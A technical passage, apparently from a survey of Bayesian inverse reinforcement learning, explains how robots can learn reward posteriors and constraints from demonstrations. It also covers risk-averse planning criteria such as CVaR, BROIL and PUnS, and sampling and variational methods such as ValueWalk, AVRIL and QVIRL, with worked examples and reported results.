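The worst-case bound ranks the only safe driver last because this driver used the right lane much more often than the demonstrator. The value-at-risk bound ranks the three policies correctly. A reward that gives a lot of weight to the right lane and little to collisions is possible, but improbable after 100 steps of careful driving.

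### Improving the worst cases

These bounds help someone choose between existing policies. Searching all possible policies for the one with the best value at risk is much harder (the problem is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method for large cases). CVaR is easier to optimise, and it doesn't ignore the worst outcomes. The method of Brown and colleagues, called BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

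λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. For the short cut, this is 4λ − 50(1 − λ), or 54λ − 50. For the detour, it is always 3. The short cut therefore wins only if λ is greater than 53/54, or about 0.98.

BROIL solves this as a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, in which the unknowns are how often the robot takes each action in each state. Once the reward samples were available, solving the problem for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

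In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, a factory must decide when to replace parts in its ageing machines. They used no demonstrations and drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over costs. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. With λ = 1, the best policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0 and CVaR over the worst 1% of cases, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines of the two middle ages. They report that policies between these extremes lose a small amount of expected return and gain significant robustness.

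"Sometimes" means that the policy chooses at random. This works as a hedge because BROIL first calculates the expected return under each reward, then measures risk from the lowest of these returns. In our example, a robot that takes the short cut on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 3 = −2.3 under either of the two bad rewards. That average is meaningful for a factory with many machines. On a single trip, however, the robot gets either −50 or 3, and a CVaR of −2.3 does not show that −50 is possible.

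The other main experiment uses a grid of white and red cells. One demonstration suggests that the expert prefers white, but it does not cover the top right corner. The shortest route from that corner to the exit crosses red cells, and the policy for the mean reward takes this route.

With λ = 0, the robot plans for the worst cases, but whether it stays on familiar terrain depends on how the user measures performance. If BROIL measures return relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoids red completely. If it uses plain return, the robot crosses one red cell, because white cells also carry penalties under some sampled rewards, and these would add up over a long detour.

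### Following several rules at once

Task specifications don't assign returns, so a planner needs another way to combine several of them. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) describes four ways. We can illustrate them with the three recharging rules from earlier. The most probable rule (0.40) has no requirement about water, the second (0.35) requires drying off afterwards, and the third (0.25) forbids water.

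The "most likely" criterion uses only the most probable rule, so the robot may recharge while wet. "Maximum coverage" counts how many rules a trajectory satisfies, without weighting them by probability. "Minimum regret" gives a trajectory +1 for each rule it satisfies and −1 for each rule it breaks, weighted by the rule's probability. The total is 2p − 1, where p is the posterior probability that the trajectory is acceptable, so this criterion is equivalent to marginalising over the rules. A robot that uses it will stay out of the water if it can, because a dry route satisfies all three rules.

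The fourth criterion, "chance constrained", takes rules from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, and drops the rest. With δ = 0.3, the robot keeps the top two rules, which have a combined probability of 0.75. It can then cross water as long as it dries off.

An improbable rule is often easy to obey. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a robot with a fork, a bowl and a plate, and two candidate formulas with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The robot does best by placing the plate, then the bowl, and leaving the fork alone. The choice of criterion matters more when rules conflict. Shah and colleagues describe a case with three rules, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, where a robot can satisfy either the two improbable rules or the probable one. Under maximum coverage, the robot satisfies the two improbable rules, while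 under minimum regret it satisfies the probable one.

In their main experiment, a robot sets a dinner table with eight objects. Two plates and a bowl form a stack, so the robot must place them in the right order. From 30 demonstrations, the learner inferred a posterior over 25 formulas, and the correct formula was only the fourth most probable. Shah and colleagues trained a policy with each criterion except maximum coverage and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation.

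| Criterion | Formulas kept | Rule violations | Different orders used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering requirements, so the robot that followed it was wrong about half the time. On a real robot arm, the policy based on this formula had 8 violations in 20 runs, while the other policies had none.

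Adding two more formulas removed almost all the errors. The correct formula ranked fourth, so it was not among the three that the planner kept, but a robot that tried to satisfy all three nearly always satisfied the correct one too. Tracking progress on more formulas takes more memory, however. The planner needed 193 states for one formula, 353 for three and 3,025 for all 25.

### Two cars at an intersection

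*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares planning on a full posterior with planning on a point estimate when another driver's aim is unknown. A robot car has to cross an intersection while an oncoming car either goes straight or turns left across its path. The hypotheses are the other car's possible destinations. Each car's best plan depends on what the other does, so the planner has to solve a game.

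A neural network trained on 560 simulated encounters draws 1,000 samples from an approximate posterior in about 7 milliseconds. One planner sorts these samples into two groups and minimises the expected cost over both. A second planner uses only the MAP destination. A third computes a maximum-likelihood estimate from the other car's recent movements, without a prior. For comparison, a fourth picks a destination at random from the learned prior and ignores how the other car moves.

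The table gives collision rates for those of the 1,500 trials in which the other car turned left. A "collision" means the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner knew the true destination.

| Planner | Other car arrives first | Robot car arrives first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| MAP estimate | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Prior only | 17.83% | 7.59% |

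Before the other car starts to turn, its movements fit both destinations about equally well. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then close to arbitrary, and a robot car that relies on it may commit to crossing in front of a car that is about to turn. The full posterior gives both destinations substantial probability, so a robot car that uses it yields. Because the cost function steeply penalizes getting too close, averaging over both destinations is enough to make the car careful, without a special measure of risk in the planner.

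The MAP estimate, which benefits from the learned prior, already achieves most of the improvement over maximum likelihood. The difference between the MAP estimate and the full posterior is based on few collisions. The rates in the first column are consistent with 129 trials, in which the MAP planner would have collided once and the maximum-likelihood planner 22 times. The rates in the second column are consistent with 580 trials, in which the full-posterior planner would have collided 5 times and the MAP planner 13 times. The test also favoured both Bayesian planners, because the other cars behaved as they had in the training data.

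The full-posterior planner had lower costs than the MAP planner when the robot car arrived first. In that case, the MAP planner sometimes entered the intersection at the same moment as the other car, so both had to brake. When the other car arrived first and turned left, the full-posterior planner had slightly higher costs than the MAP planner, and both had lower costs than the maximum likelihood planner. When the other car went straight, the MAP planner was the most efficient, and the full-posterior planner was a little too cautious in a few trials.

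### The cost of caution

A common objection to risk-averse planning is that it makes robots too timid to be useful. Brown and colleagues share this concern, citing a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway and a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava. They mainly criticize methods that plan for the worst possible reward, however improbable.

Such methods are not even reliably cautious. Suppose the detour has a return of −60 under one reward in a thousand. A planner that compares only the worst cases will prefer the short cut, whose worst return is −50, although the short cut is a hundred times as likely to end badly. A planner that uses CVaR will choose the detour, because its average return over the worst 10% of cases is still 2.4.

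CVaR can also lead to more caution than the user intended. At λ = 0.9, the short cut scores 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1.4, well below the detour's 3, though a user might expect the robot to choose mostly by the average at that setting. The same λ can have almost no effect on another task where the worst cases are mild, so a user would need to see what the robot does at several settings before choosing one.

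There is also a more basic objection. If −50 correctly measures how bad the harm is, the mean already takes it into account, and a robot that always takes the detour gives up 1 unit per trip on average. This would be a good argument if each trip drew a new reward, because gains and losses would even out over many trips. But the uncertainty is about a single true reward. If the ground is dangerous, it is dangerous every time. Over 100 trips, the short cut returns either 1,000 or −5,000, and the detour returns 300. (A robot that notices the harm could stop after the first trip, but by then it may be too late.)

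The measured drawbacks vary a lot between tasks. They were small in the factory and at the intersection. At the dinner table, the robot using minimum regret placed objects in fewer than half as many different orders as it did under the chance-constrained policies. This matters only if people want variety or the robot has to work around a missing object, and with minimum regret it could still place the other objects first when one was out of sight. The drawbacks were large in other tasks: Ellis and colleagues' robot drove more than 60% further on one of its three routes to avoid mud, and Zhou and Li's safest cart dropped its pole almost at once.

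Better information can reduce both risk and unnecessary caution. Jain and colleagues ran a version of the intersection in which the oncoming vehicle was sometimes a truck, and a height limit prevented trucks from turning left. A planner given only the other vehicle's motion steered away from trucks unnecessarily. When the learner also received an image of the vehicle, it recognised the trucks and the robot car drove straight on. The collision rate with left-turning cars also fell, from 1.73% to 0.58%.

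### Choosing what to ask

A robot can get better information by asking the expert. In the example with 20 rewards, suppose the expert can tell the robot whether the ground is dangerous. The robot will then take the shortcut in 18 cases out of 20 and the detour in the other two, for a mean return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. Its CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of cases, is 3. Without asking, it can get a mean of 4 or a CVaR of 3, but not both. A planner that maximizes the mean return should therefore ask if doing so lowers the return by less than 5.3.

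The expert can also answer with a demonstration, starting from a point where the short cut would save two steps. If the expert has β = 1 and never enters dangerous ground, one detour raises the probability of danger from 0.10 to 0.48, as in the first example of Bayes' rule, and one crossing lowers it to zero.

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and colleagues use value at risk to decide which state to ask the expert about. The robot acts on a single hypothesis, its MAP reward, but uses the posterior to judge when that is too dangerous. It computes the policy for the MAP reward, then calculates how much this policy would lose from each possible starting state under each reward sampled from the posterior. It asks the expert what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, adds the answer to its demonstrations and repeats the process. It stops when the highest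 value at risk is below a limit, which the user can set as a percentage of the best possible return.

If the short cut and the detour are the only policies, the MAP policy has zero loss under 18 of the 20 rewards and a loss of 53 under the other two. Its value at risk is therefore 53 at the 95% level, so the robot asks, but zero at the 90% level, where the robot takes the short cut without asking.

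In a grid built so that few starting states were informative, a robot that asked about random states needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring its worst loss below 0.01 as one that chose states by value at risk. The advantage was smaller in ordinary random grids. Brown and colleagues also tested a version in which the robot shows a trajectory and the expert marks the good and bad parts. Choosing the most informative trajectory instead did better per question, but it took 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 seconds for value at risk.

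Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when value at risk is highest at one starting state, the large loss may come from a bad choice much later on the route, where a question would be more useful. They find a worse problem with requesting demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One corner of their grid is a jail that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally useless, so the expert chooses among them at random, and the learner can keep asking about the jail forever without learning anything.

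The goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC): with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is within ε of the best possible. For each state and each alternative action, the program estimates how much the robot would gain by taking that action instead of its own choice and acting optimally afterwards. It sorts these gains into three classes: no gain, a gain below ε(1 − γ), and a larger gain. It then requests a demonstration from the starting state expected to reveal the most about which class each gain belongs to.

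The factor 1 − γ is there because small losses accumulate. A robot that loses ε(1 − γ) at every step loses ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε in total. The classes also reduce the number of questions the robot has to ask. If the robot already knows that it should avoid both lava and water, it doesn't need to find out which is worse.

Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations this takes, the first such guarantee for active IRL with experts who make mistakes. The bound assumes finitely many states and actions and a known β. Like value at risk, a PAC guarantee limits the probability of a large loss but not its size. The short cut meets the standard for δ = 0.1, however small ε is, because it is the best policy with probability 0.9. A user who wants to rule out the −50 has to choose a smaller δ. The robot will then probably have to ask more questions, and it has to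 recompute the posterior after each answer.

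## Computing a posterior over reward functions

Recomputing a posterior is easy with only a few hypotheses. Ellis and colleagues allowed 64 reward functions, so a program could multiply the prior by the likelihood for each one and divide each product by their sum. If each tile of an 8×8 grid could have one of four rewards, there would be 4^64 reward functions, or about 3 × 10^38, far too many to score one by one.

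When rewards are continuous, the total becomes an integral with one dimension for each tile:

P(D) = ∫ P(D | R) P(R) dR.

Except in a few special cases, this integral has no exact solution, so the posterior has no closed form. The trouble comes from the optimal Q-values in the likelihood, which satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) max Q*(s′, a′).

The sum is over next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Because of the maximum, the formula for the likelihood changes whenever a change in the rewards makes a different action best.

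The Bellman equation also means that evaluating the likelihood even once takes a lot of computation. Q* appears on both sides, so a program has to start from a guess and apply the equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. With γ = 0.9, each pass reduces the largest error by at least 10%, and reducing it a hundredfold can take 44 passes. Solving this planning problem lets the program evaluate the likelihood of one reward function, and it may need to repeat the process thousands of times.

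### A random walk over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a distribution by a random walk. In the long run the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its probability, so the points it visits can serve as samples. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, works like this:

1. Lay a grid with spacing δ over the possible rewards. Start at a random point R and find its optimal policy π.
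2. Pick a neighbouring point R′ at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values of the old policy π under R′.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses, update the policy, starting from π.
5. Move to R′ with probability P(R′ | D) / P(R | D), or for certain if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay at R. Then return to step 2.

P(D) cancels in the ratio, so the program never has to calculate the integral. Suppose R′ is three times as probable as R. The walk always accepts a move from R to R′ but accepts the reverse move only one time in three, so it spends three times as long at R′.

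Steps 3 and 4 save a good deal of planning. The Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards, so updating them takes little computation. A small change in the rewards usually leaves the best policy the same or nearly the same, so the program rarely has to plan from scratch.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. But the proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They regard this as harmless because the mean reward can be scaled back up afterwards without changing its optimal policy. However, halving every reward has the same effect as halving β. If β stays fixed, the theorem covers an expert who acts more randomly as the number of states grows. Raising β to compensate makes the bound on the number of steps grow exponentially.

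The step size is also a problem in practice. A random walk with small steps produces nearly identical samples, while a walk with large steps has most of its moves rejected (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### Sampling values and working back to rewards

Their own method, ValueWalk, reverses the calculation. It is hard to get from rewards to Q-values, but easy to get from Q-values to rewards, because the Bellman equation can be rearranged:

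R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) max Q*(s′, a′).

For example, if a step has a Q-value of 8 and leads to a tile where the best Q-value is 10, then with γ = 0.9 the step's reward must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. Calculating all the rewards this way takes a single pass through the states, with no planning.

ValueWalk therefore walks through possible sets of Q-values. At each step, it proposes a Q-value for every state and action, and calculates the rewards that would produce them. It gets the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards, then accepts or rejects the Q-values and rewards together. Switching from rewards to Q-values changes the scale, so the prior density needs a Jacobian factor, as the share of forbidden tiles did when it became log-odds. (In practice, Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the factor made no significant difference to the samples.)

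Because no step requires solving a planning problem, the program can also calculate the slope of the posterior. ValueWalk uses the slope in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows it to make long moves that still end at probable points. The table shows how many seconds of computing time one effective sample takes. An effective sample carries as much information as one independent draw.

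| Method | 9 tiles | 36 tiles | 144 tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, drawing 1,000 effective samples for the largest grid would take about 68 hours with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. The Hamiltonian moves make sampling about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values makes it a further 24 times faster.

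On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors. The expert heads for the top right corner, where the trip ends. Most samples give the corner a positive reward, but some give it a mildly negative one and other tiles more negative ones, because the expert might be going to the corner to escape from worse tiles. The single most probable reward function would include only one of these explanations.

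ValueWalk also works with continuous states, by sampling the parameters of a function that computes Q-values, such as a neural network. This is slow, and training took between 2 and 19 hours on a graphics card for three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft.

### Using rankings to avoid planning

Another way to avoid planning is to change the evidence. Bayesian REX, the method that Brown and colleagues used for Atari games, learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked. If recording j ranks above recording i, the likelihood of that preference under reward R is

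exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))),

where R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards along the two recordings. For returns of 5 and 3 and β = 1, the probability that the first recording ranks higher is 0.88. The program only adds up rewards along existing recordings, so it doesn't need to know the best policy or even have access to the game.

To make this faster still, Brown and colleagues first train a neural network to turn each screen into a short list of features. They then freeze the network and sample only the weights of a reward that is linear in those features. A laptop can then draw 100,000 samples in 5 minutes.

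The speed comes with two limitations. The posterior covers uncertainty about the weights but not the features, so if the network fails to represent some hazard, no sampled reward can penalise it. Someone also has to supply the rankings, and Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these are not always available.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

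Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation problem. The designer picks a family of simple distributions, often Gaussians, and a program looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior p. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log q − log p, which is zero when q and p are identical.

The program can't calculate the divergence from the posterior directly, but it can use the identity

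log P(D) = E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior).

The left side doesn't depend on q, so maximising the sum of the first two terms on the right minimises the third. That sum is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term is larger when q gives more probability to rewards that explain the demonstrations well, and its second penalises q for differing from the prior.

The divergence is not symmetric. It averages over q, so it penalises q heavily for assigning probability to rewards that are improbable under the posterior, but hardly at all for leaving out probable ones. If the posterior has several peaks, the best bell curve may cover one of them and miss the rest, much as a MAP estimate does.

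Chan and van der Schaar applied variational inference to rewards in a method called AVRIL. A neural network takes in a state and outputs a mean and a variance for that state's reward. Computing the first term of the ELBO would then require the Q-values for every reward function drawn from q. In complicated environments, finding them can take hours for a single reward function.

AVRIL avoids this by training one set of Q-values alongside the distribution q over rewards. The Q-values imply certain rewards through the Bellman equation, and the training penalises Q-values whose implied rewards are improbable under q, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Chan and van der Schaar themselves describe the shortcut as "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values corresponds to a single reward function rather than a whole distribution.

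With this shortcut, AVRIL could train on hospital records in minutes. It predicted whether doctors would put an intensive-care patient on a ventilator with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a network that only copied the doctors' actions. When the decision also included antibiotics, the figures were 75.4% and 70.0%. But these tests measure how well the Q-values predict actions, so a good score doesn't mean that the spread of the reward distribution is right.

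### A Gaussian model of Q-values

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, combines variational inference with ValueWalk's method of computing rewards from Q-values instead of the reverse. It fits a Gaussian distribution over the optimal Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value, along with an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. State-action pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values. These correlations are essential because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the expert's probabilities. The demonstrations can therefore determine the difference between two Q-values precisely while leaving both values uncertain. For example, if each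 has a standard deviation of 10 but their difference has a standard deviation of only 1, their correlation must be 0.995.

To calculate the likelihood, Bajgar and colleagues have to average the softmax over all the Q-values that the Gaussian allows. They use an approximation that reduces the gap between two actions when the gap is uncertain. If one action's mean Q-value is higher by m and the variance of the difference is v, the formula replaces βm with

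βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²).

With two actions, β = 1 and m = 2, the expert chooses the better one with probability 0.88 if v is 0 and 0.73 if v is 10.

The step back to rewards uses the same rearranged Bellman equation as ValueWalk. The larger of two Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates the largest Q-value with a method that Clark published in 1961. It calculates the exact mean and variance of the larger of the first two actions' Q-values and treats that larger value as Gaussian. It then repeats the calculation with this Gaussian and the third action's Q-value, and so on.

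A simpler version uses only the action with the highest mean. Suppose two actions have independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger of the two has a mean of 0.56, but the simpler version would use 0, so it would underestimate the value of the next state and overestimate the reward for getting there. Bajgar and colleagues found that this version still works fairly well, and recommend starting with it.

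Once the rewards also have a Gaussian distribution, the program can calculate the divergence from a Gaussian prior exactly and train everything by gradient descent. The training objective resembles the ELBO, but it takes the logarithm of an average probability instead of averaging the logarithms, so it penalises a wide distribution less.

### One hundred random grids

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on the 100 random 8×8 grids described earlier, where the learner sees five demonstrations of five steps. They drew each tile's reward from a Gaussian and used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as a reference for the true posterior.

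A 90% credible interval is a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, according to the learner's posterior. If the posterior is well calibrated, about 90% of the true rewards should fall inside their intervals. The last column gives the distance from the reference, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Distance from ValueWalk's posterior |
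| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0 |
| QVIRL | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.486 |
| AVRIL | 0.521 | 0.727 | 1.704 |

Nearly half of the true rewards fell outside AVRIL's intervals, when only a tenth should have. This happened even though Bajgar and colleagues had helped AVRIL by adapting it to use the transition probabilities and choosing the λ that brought it closest to the reference on ten other grids.

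Coverage alone is a weak test, though. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported its prior would also have coverage of about 0.90, because the true rewards came from that prior. So we also need to look at what the robot can do with each posterior.

From each method's posterior, Bajgar and colleagues computed one policy that maximises the mean return and another that maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of rewards. For every method, they used ValueWalk's samples to calculate the scores in the last two columns. As before, a random policy scores 0 under the true reward and the optimal policy scores 100.

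| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean return over the posterior | CVaR over the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
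| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy comes close to ValueWalk's, so its posterior contains useful information as well as having good coverage. Optimising for CVaR raised CVaR by only 2.2 points for ValueWalk and 0.7 for QVIRL, both less than the standard errors, and QVIRL's mean return fell by 16.8 points. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. They also write that optimising CVaR lowers the mean return for all methods, but it raised AVRIL's from 5.4 to 27.1.

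The learner had the correct β in these tests. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL with wrong values of β. With few demonstrations, it did best when it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one. In general, a β that was slightly too low hurt performance less than one that was too high.

### A posterior that is too narrow

An approximate posterior can be about as overconfident as a point estimate. On a 3×3 grid with one hazard, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's approximate posterior had a standard deviation below 0.2 for five of the nine tiles, when it should have been between 40 and 64. Suppose a tile's reward has a mean of 0 and a safety check needs the probability that it is below −30. With a standard deviation of 50, that probability is 27%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is practically zero, as it would be with a point estimate of 0.

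The rewards can't vary much because they have to be consistent with a single set of Q-values, even though many other sets would explain the demonstrations equally well. How much they can vary depends on λ. When Bajgar and colleagues raised λ from 0.2 to 0.5, the standard deviation fell below 0.001 for eight of the nine tiles, and when they lowered it to 0.1, the posterior essentially went back to the prior.

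A learner with too narrow a posterior also has trouble choosing which demonstrations to request. In another test on random grids, the learner could request up to 30 more demonstrations from starting points of its choice. QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

Outside a test, nobody knows the true reward, so nobody can measure how often a method's intervals contain it. A designer can compare a fast method with ValueWalk on the same small problem, but this doesn't guarantee that the fast method will work equally well on a large one. QVIRL has no weight like λ to tune on the grids, but for continuous states it needs one to balance the prior against the likelihood. It also learns only from the states in its training data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states that the expert did not visit, for example from the robot's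 own trial runs, because uncertainty matters most in those states.

### Why the best policy looks dangerous

The optimal policy for the true reward has a CVaR of −4.1, compared with 59.9 for ValueWalk's mean policy, because it does not avoid tiles whose rewards the demonstrations leave uncertain.

A low score under the posterior can therefore mean that a policy is bad or just that the demonstrations don't show it to be good. An approval test based on CVaR would reject the best policy for these grids. A policy with the same route could be disastrous in another grid where the expert gave the same demonstrations, so the low score isn't a fault in the posterior. Demonstrations from the areas missing from the current set would help tell the two cases apart.

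High scores also need some caution, because ValueWalk's mean policy has a much higher return over the posterior than under the true reward. If the prior and the model of the expert are right, the two returns should agree on average before rescaling. Rescaling may explain part of the gap. The way the grids were built may also explain part of it, because the program made the trip end at the tiles with the highest rewards. The learner's prior ignored this, so the learner may have overestimated how much reward the robot could collect by staying on other tiles.

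### Comparison with point estimates

Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on two Atari games from 20 demonstrations of each, with only the pixels on the screen as input. They compared it with IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values. In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 and IQ-Learn 20.0. In Space Invaders, they scored 701 and 740. Both differences are within the range expected from chance.

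QVIRL predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings better than IQ-Learn did. Its average log-likelihood was −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, compared with −12.43 and −8.99 for IQ-Learn. This measure heavily penalises a method for giving a very low probability to an action the expert then takes, so it favours methods that allow for their own uncertainty. It doesn't test the reward posterior in states the expert never visited, and on Atari there was no reference posterior to compare with.

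Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Bayesian REX had already learned a posterior over rewards from Atari screens, but it needed ranked demonstrations and froze its image features before sampling.

QVIRL's advantage in imitation shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In a spacecraft-landing task and a driving simulation, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods. All the methods reached that level with 15 demonstrations of the landing task or 3 of the driving task, though QVIRL's results varied less between runs.

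None of QVIRL's tables includes a policy for the MAP reward, so they don't show whether the posterior mean is a better choice than the mode. IQ-Learn keeps a single set of Q-values but does not search for the peak of a posterior over rewards. One could test this directly by running Choi and Kim's gradient method on the same 100 grids and comparing its policy with the one for ValueWalk's mean.

QVIRL's posterior could not provide such a test, because the peak of a Gaussian is also its mean. A robot that used only QVIRL's most probable reward would follow the same policy as one that used its mean reward, so the benefit of keeping the full posterior comes entirely from its spread.

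An example from Bajgar and colleagues shows how the posterior's spread can change a decision. A robot knows the reward of every tile on a grid except one, which lies on a short cut to the goal. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and it sees one demonstration that fits either taking the short cut or going round. Under the mean reward, the short cut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the robot crosses the unknown tile. If it instead plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the short cut's value drops to 2.7 and the robot goes round.

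## Inferring which states are forbidden

When a robot only needs to learn which states it may enter, each hypothesis is a constraint set, which the robot can reuse on a new task. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that imitation is hard to extend to new tasks, and argues that when the expert's data is suboptimal or inexact, it would be better to learn only the safety aspects.

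Each state is either forbidden or allowed, so a map with n states has 2^n possible constraint sets, or about 2.4 × 10^24 for a 9×9 grid. Computing the exact posterior requires summing over all of them, unless each state's probability can be worked out without considering the others.

Each state can be considered separately if a trip consists of independent choices and the prior treats the states as independent. Suppose every trip passes 40 forks in a row, and each fork offers one way over a doubtful tile and another way round it. Z is then a product of 40 sums with two terms each, and 40 small calculations replace a sum over about a trillion possible sets of forbidden tiles. But doubtful tiles often lie on competing routes. A ban on one then makes the expert more likely to cross the others, so the tiles can't be considered separately.

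### How a ban raises the likelihood

Suppose four routes lead to a goal, over a road (4 steps), a bridge (4 steps), a field (6 steps) and a hill (10 steps). A fifth place, a quarry, is not on any route. Each of these five places is a single state that may be forbidden. Every step has a reward of −1, and β = 1. The expert takes the road on each of five trips.

Scobee and Sastry start from a nominal model, which contains the reward and all possible moves but none of the unknown constraints. Relative to the road's weight of 1, the trajectory model gives the bridge a weight of 1, the field 0.135 and the hill 0.002. The four weights sum to Z = 2.138, so the expert should take the road on 1/2.138, or 47%, of trips.

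As before, a constraint removes every route that breaks it, so Z shrinks and the remaining routes become more probable. Forbidding the bridge lowers Z to 1.138 and raises the probability of the road to 88%. Forbidding the field too raises it to 99.8%, and forbidding the hill as well raises it to 100%. Forbidding the quarry changes nothing.

For a constraint set C and N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is

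P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)^N,

where the product runs over the demonstrations. If any demonstration breaks a constraint in C, the likelihood is zero. The numerator is the same for every set that survives this test, so the maximum-likelihood set is the surviving set with the smallest Z, as *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) also notes. In other words, the best set removes as much probability as possible from the nominal model without ruling out a demonstration.

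*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the method to environments with randomness. It also shows that a program can compute the likelihoods of all the candidate constraints from the solution to a single control problem.

### Building the set one constraint at a time

Finding the best combination of constraints is an NP-hard problem, so Scobee and Sastry use a greedy search:

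1. Calculate the probability that a trip passes through each candidate state, given the constraints chosen so far.
2. Discard any candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Choose the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
4. If adding it would bring the model's distribution over routes hardly any closer to the recorded one, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

The candidates can also be actions, or features that several states share, such as a type of terrain. Step 1 needs the chance that a trip visits a state at least once. The standard algorithm for maximum entropy IRL calculates the expected number of visits instead, so Scobee and Sastry modified it to count each state at most once per trip.

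They also prove that, after choosing i constraints, the greedy search has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This fraction is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee covers only the probability removed, so the chosen constraints can meet it easily and still forbid harmless states.

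Step 4 measures closeness with the KL divergence. For this model, adding a state reduces the divergence by −log(1 − m), where m is the probability from step 1. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use, the search adds a state whenever m is above 9.5%. They wanted a rule that doesn't involve the number of demonstrations, because the probability of a whole set of demonstrations depends on its size.

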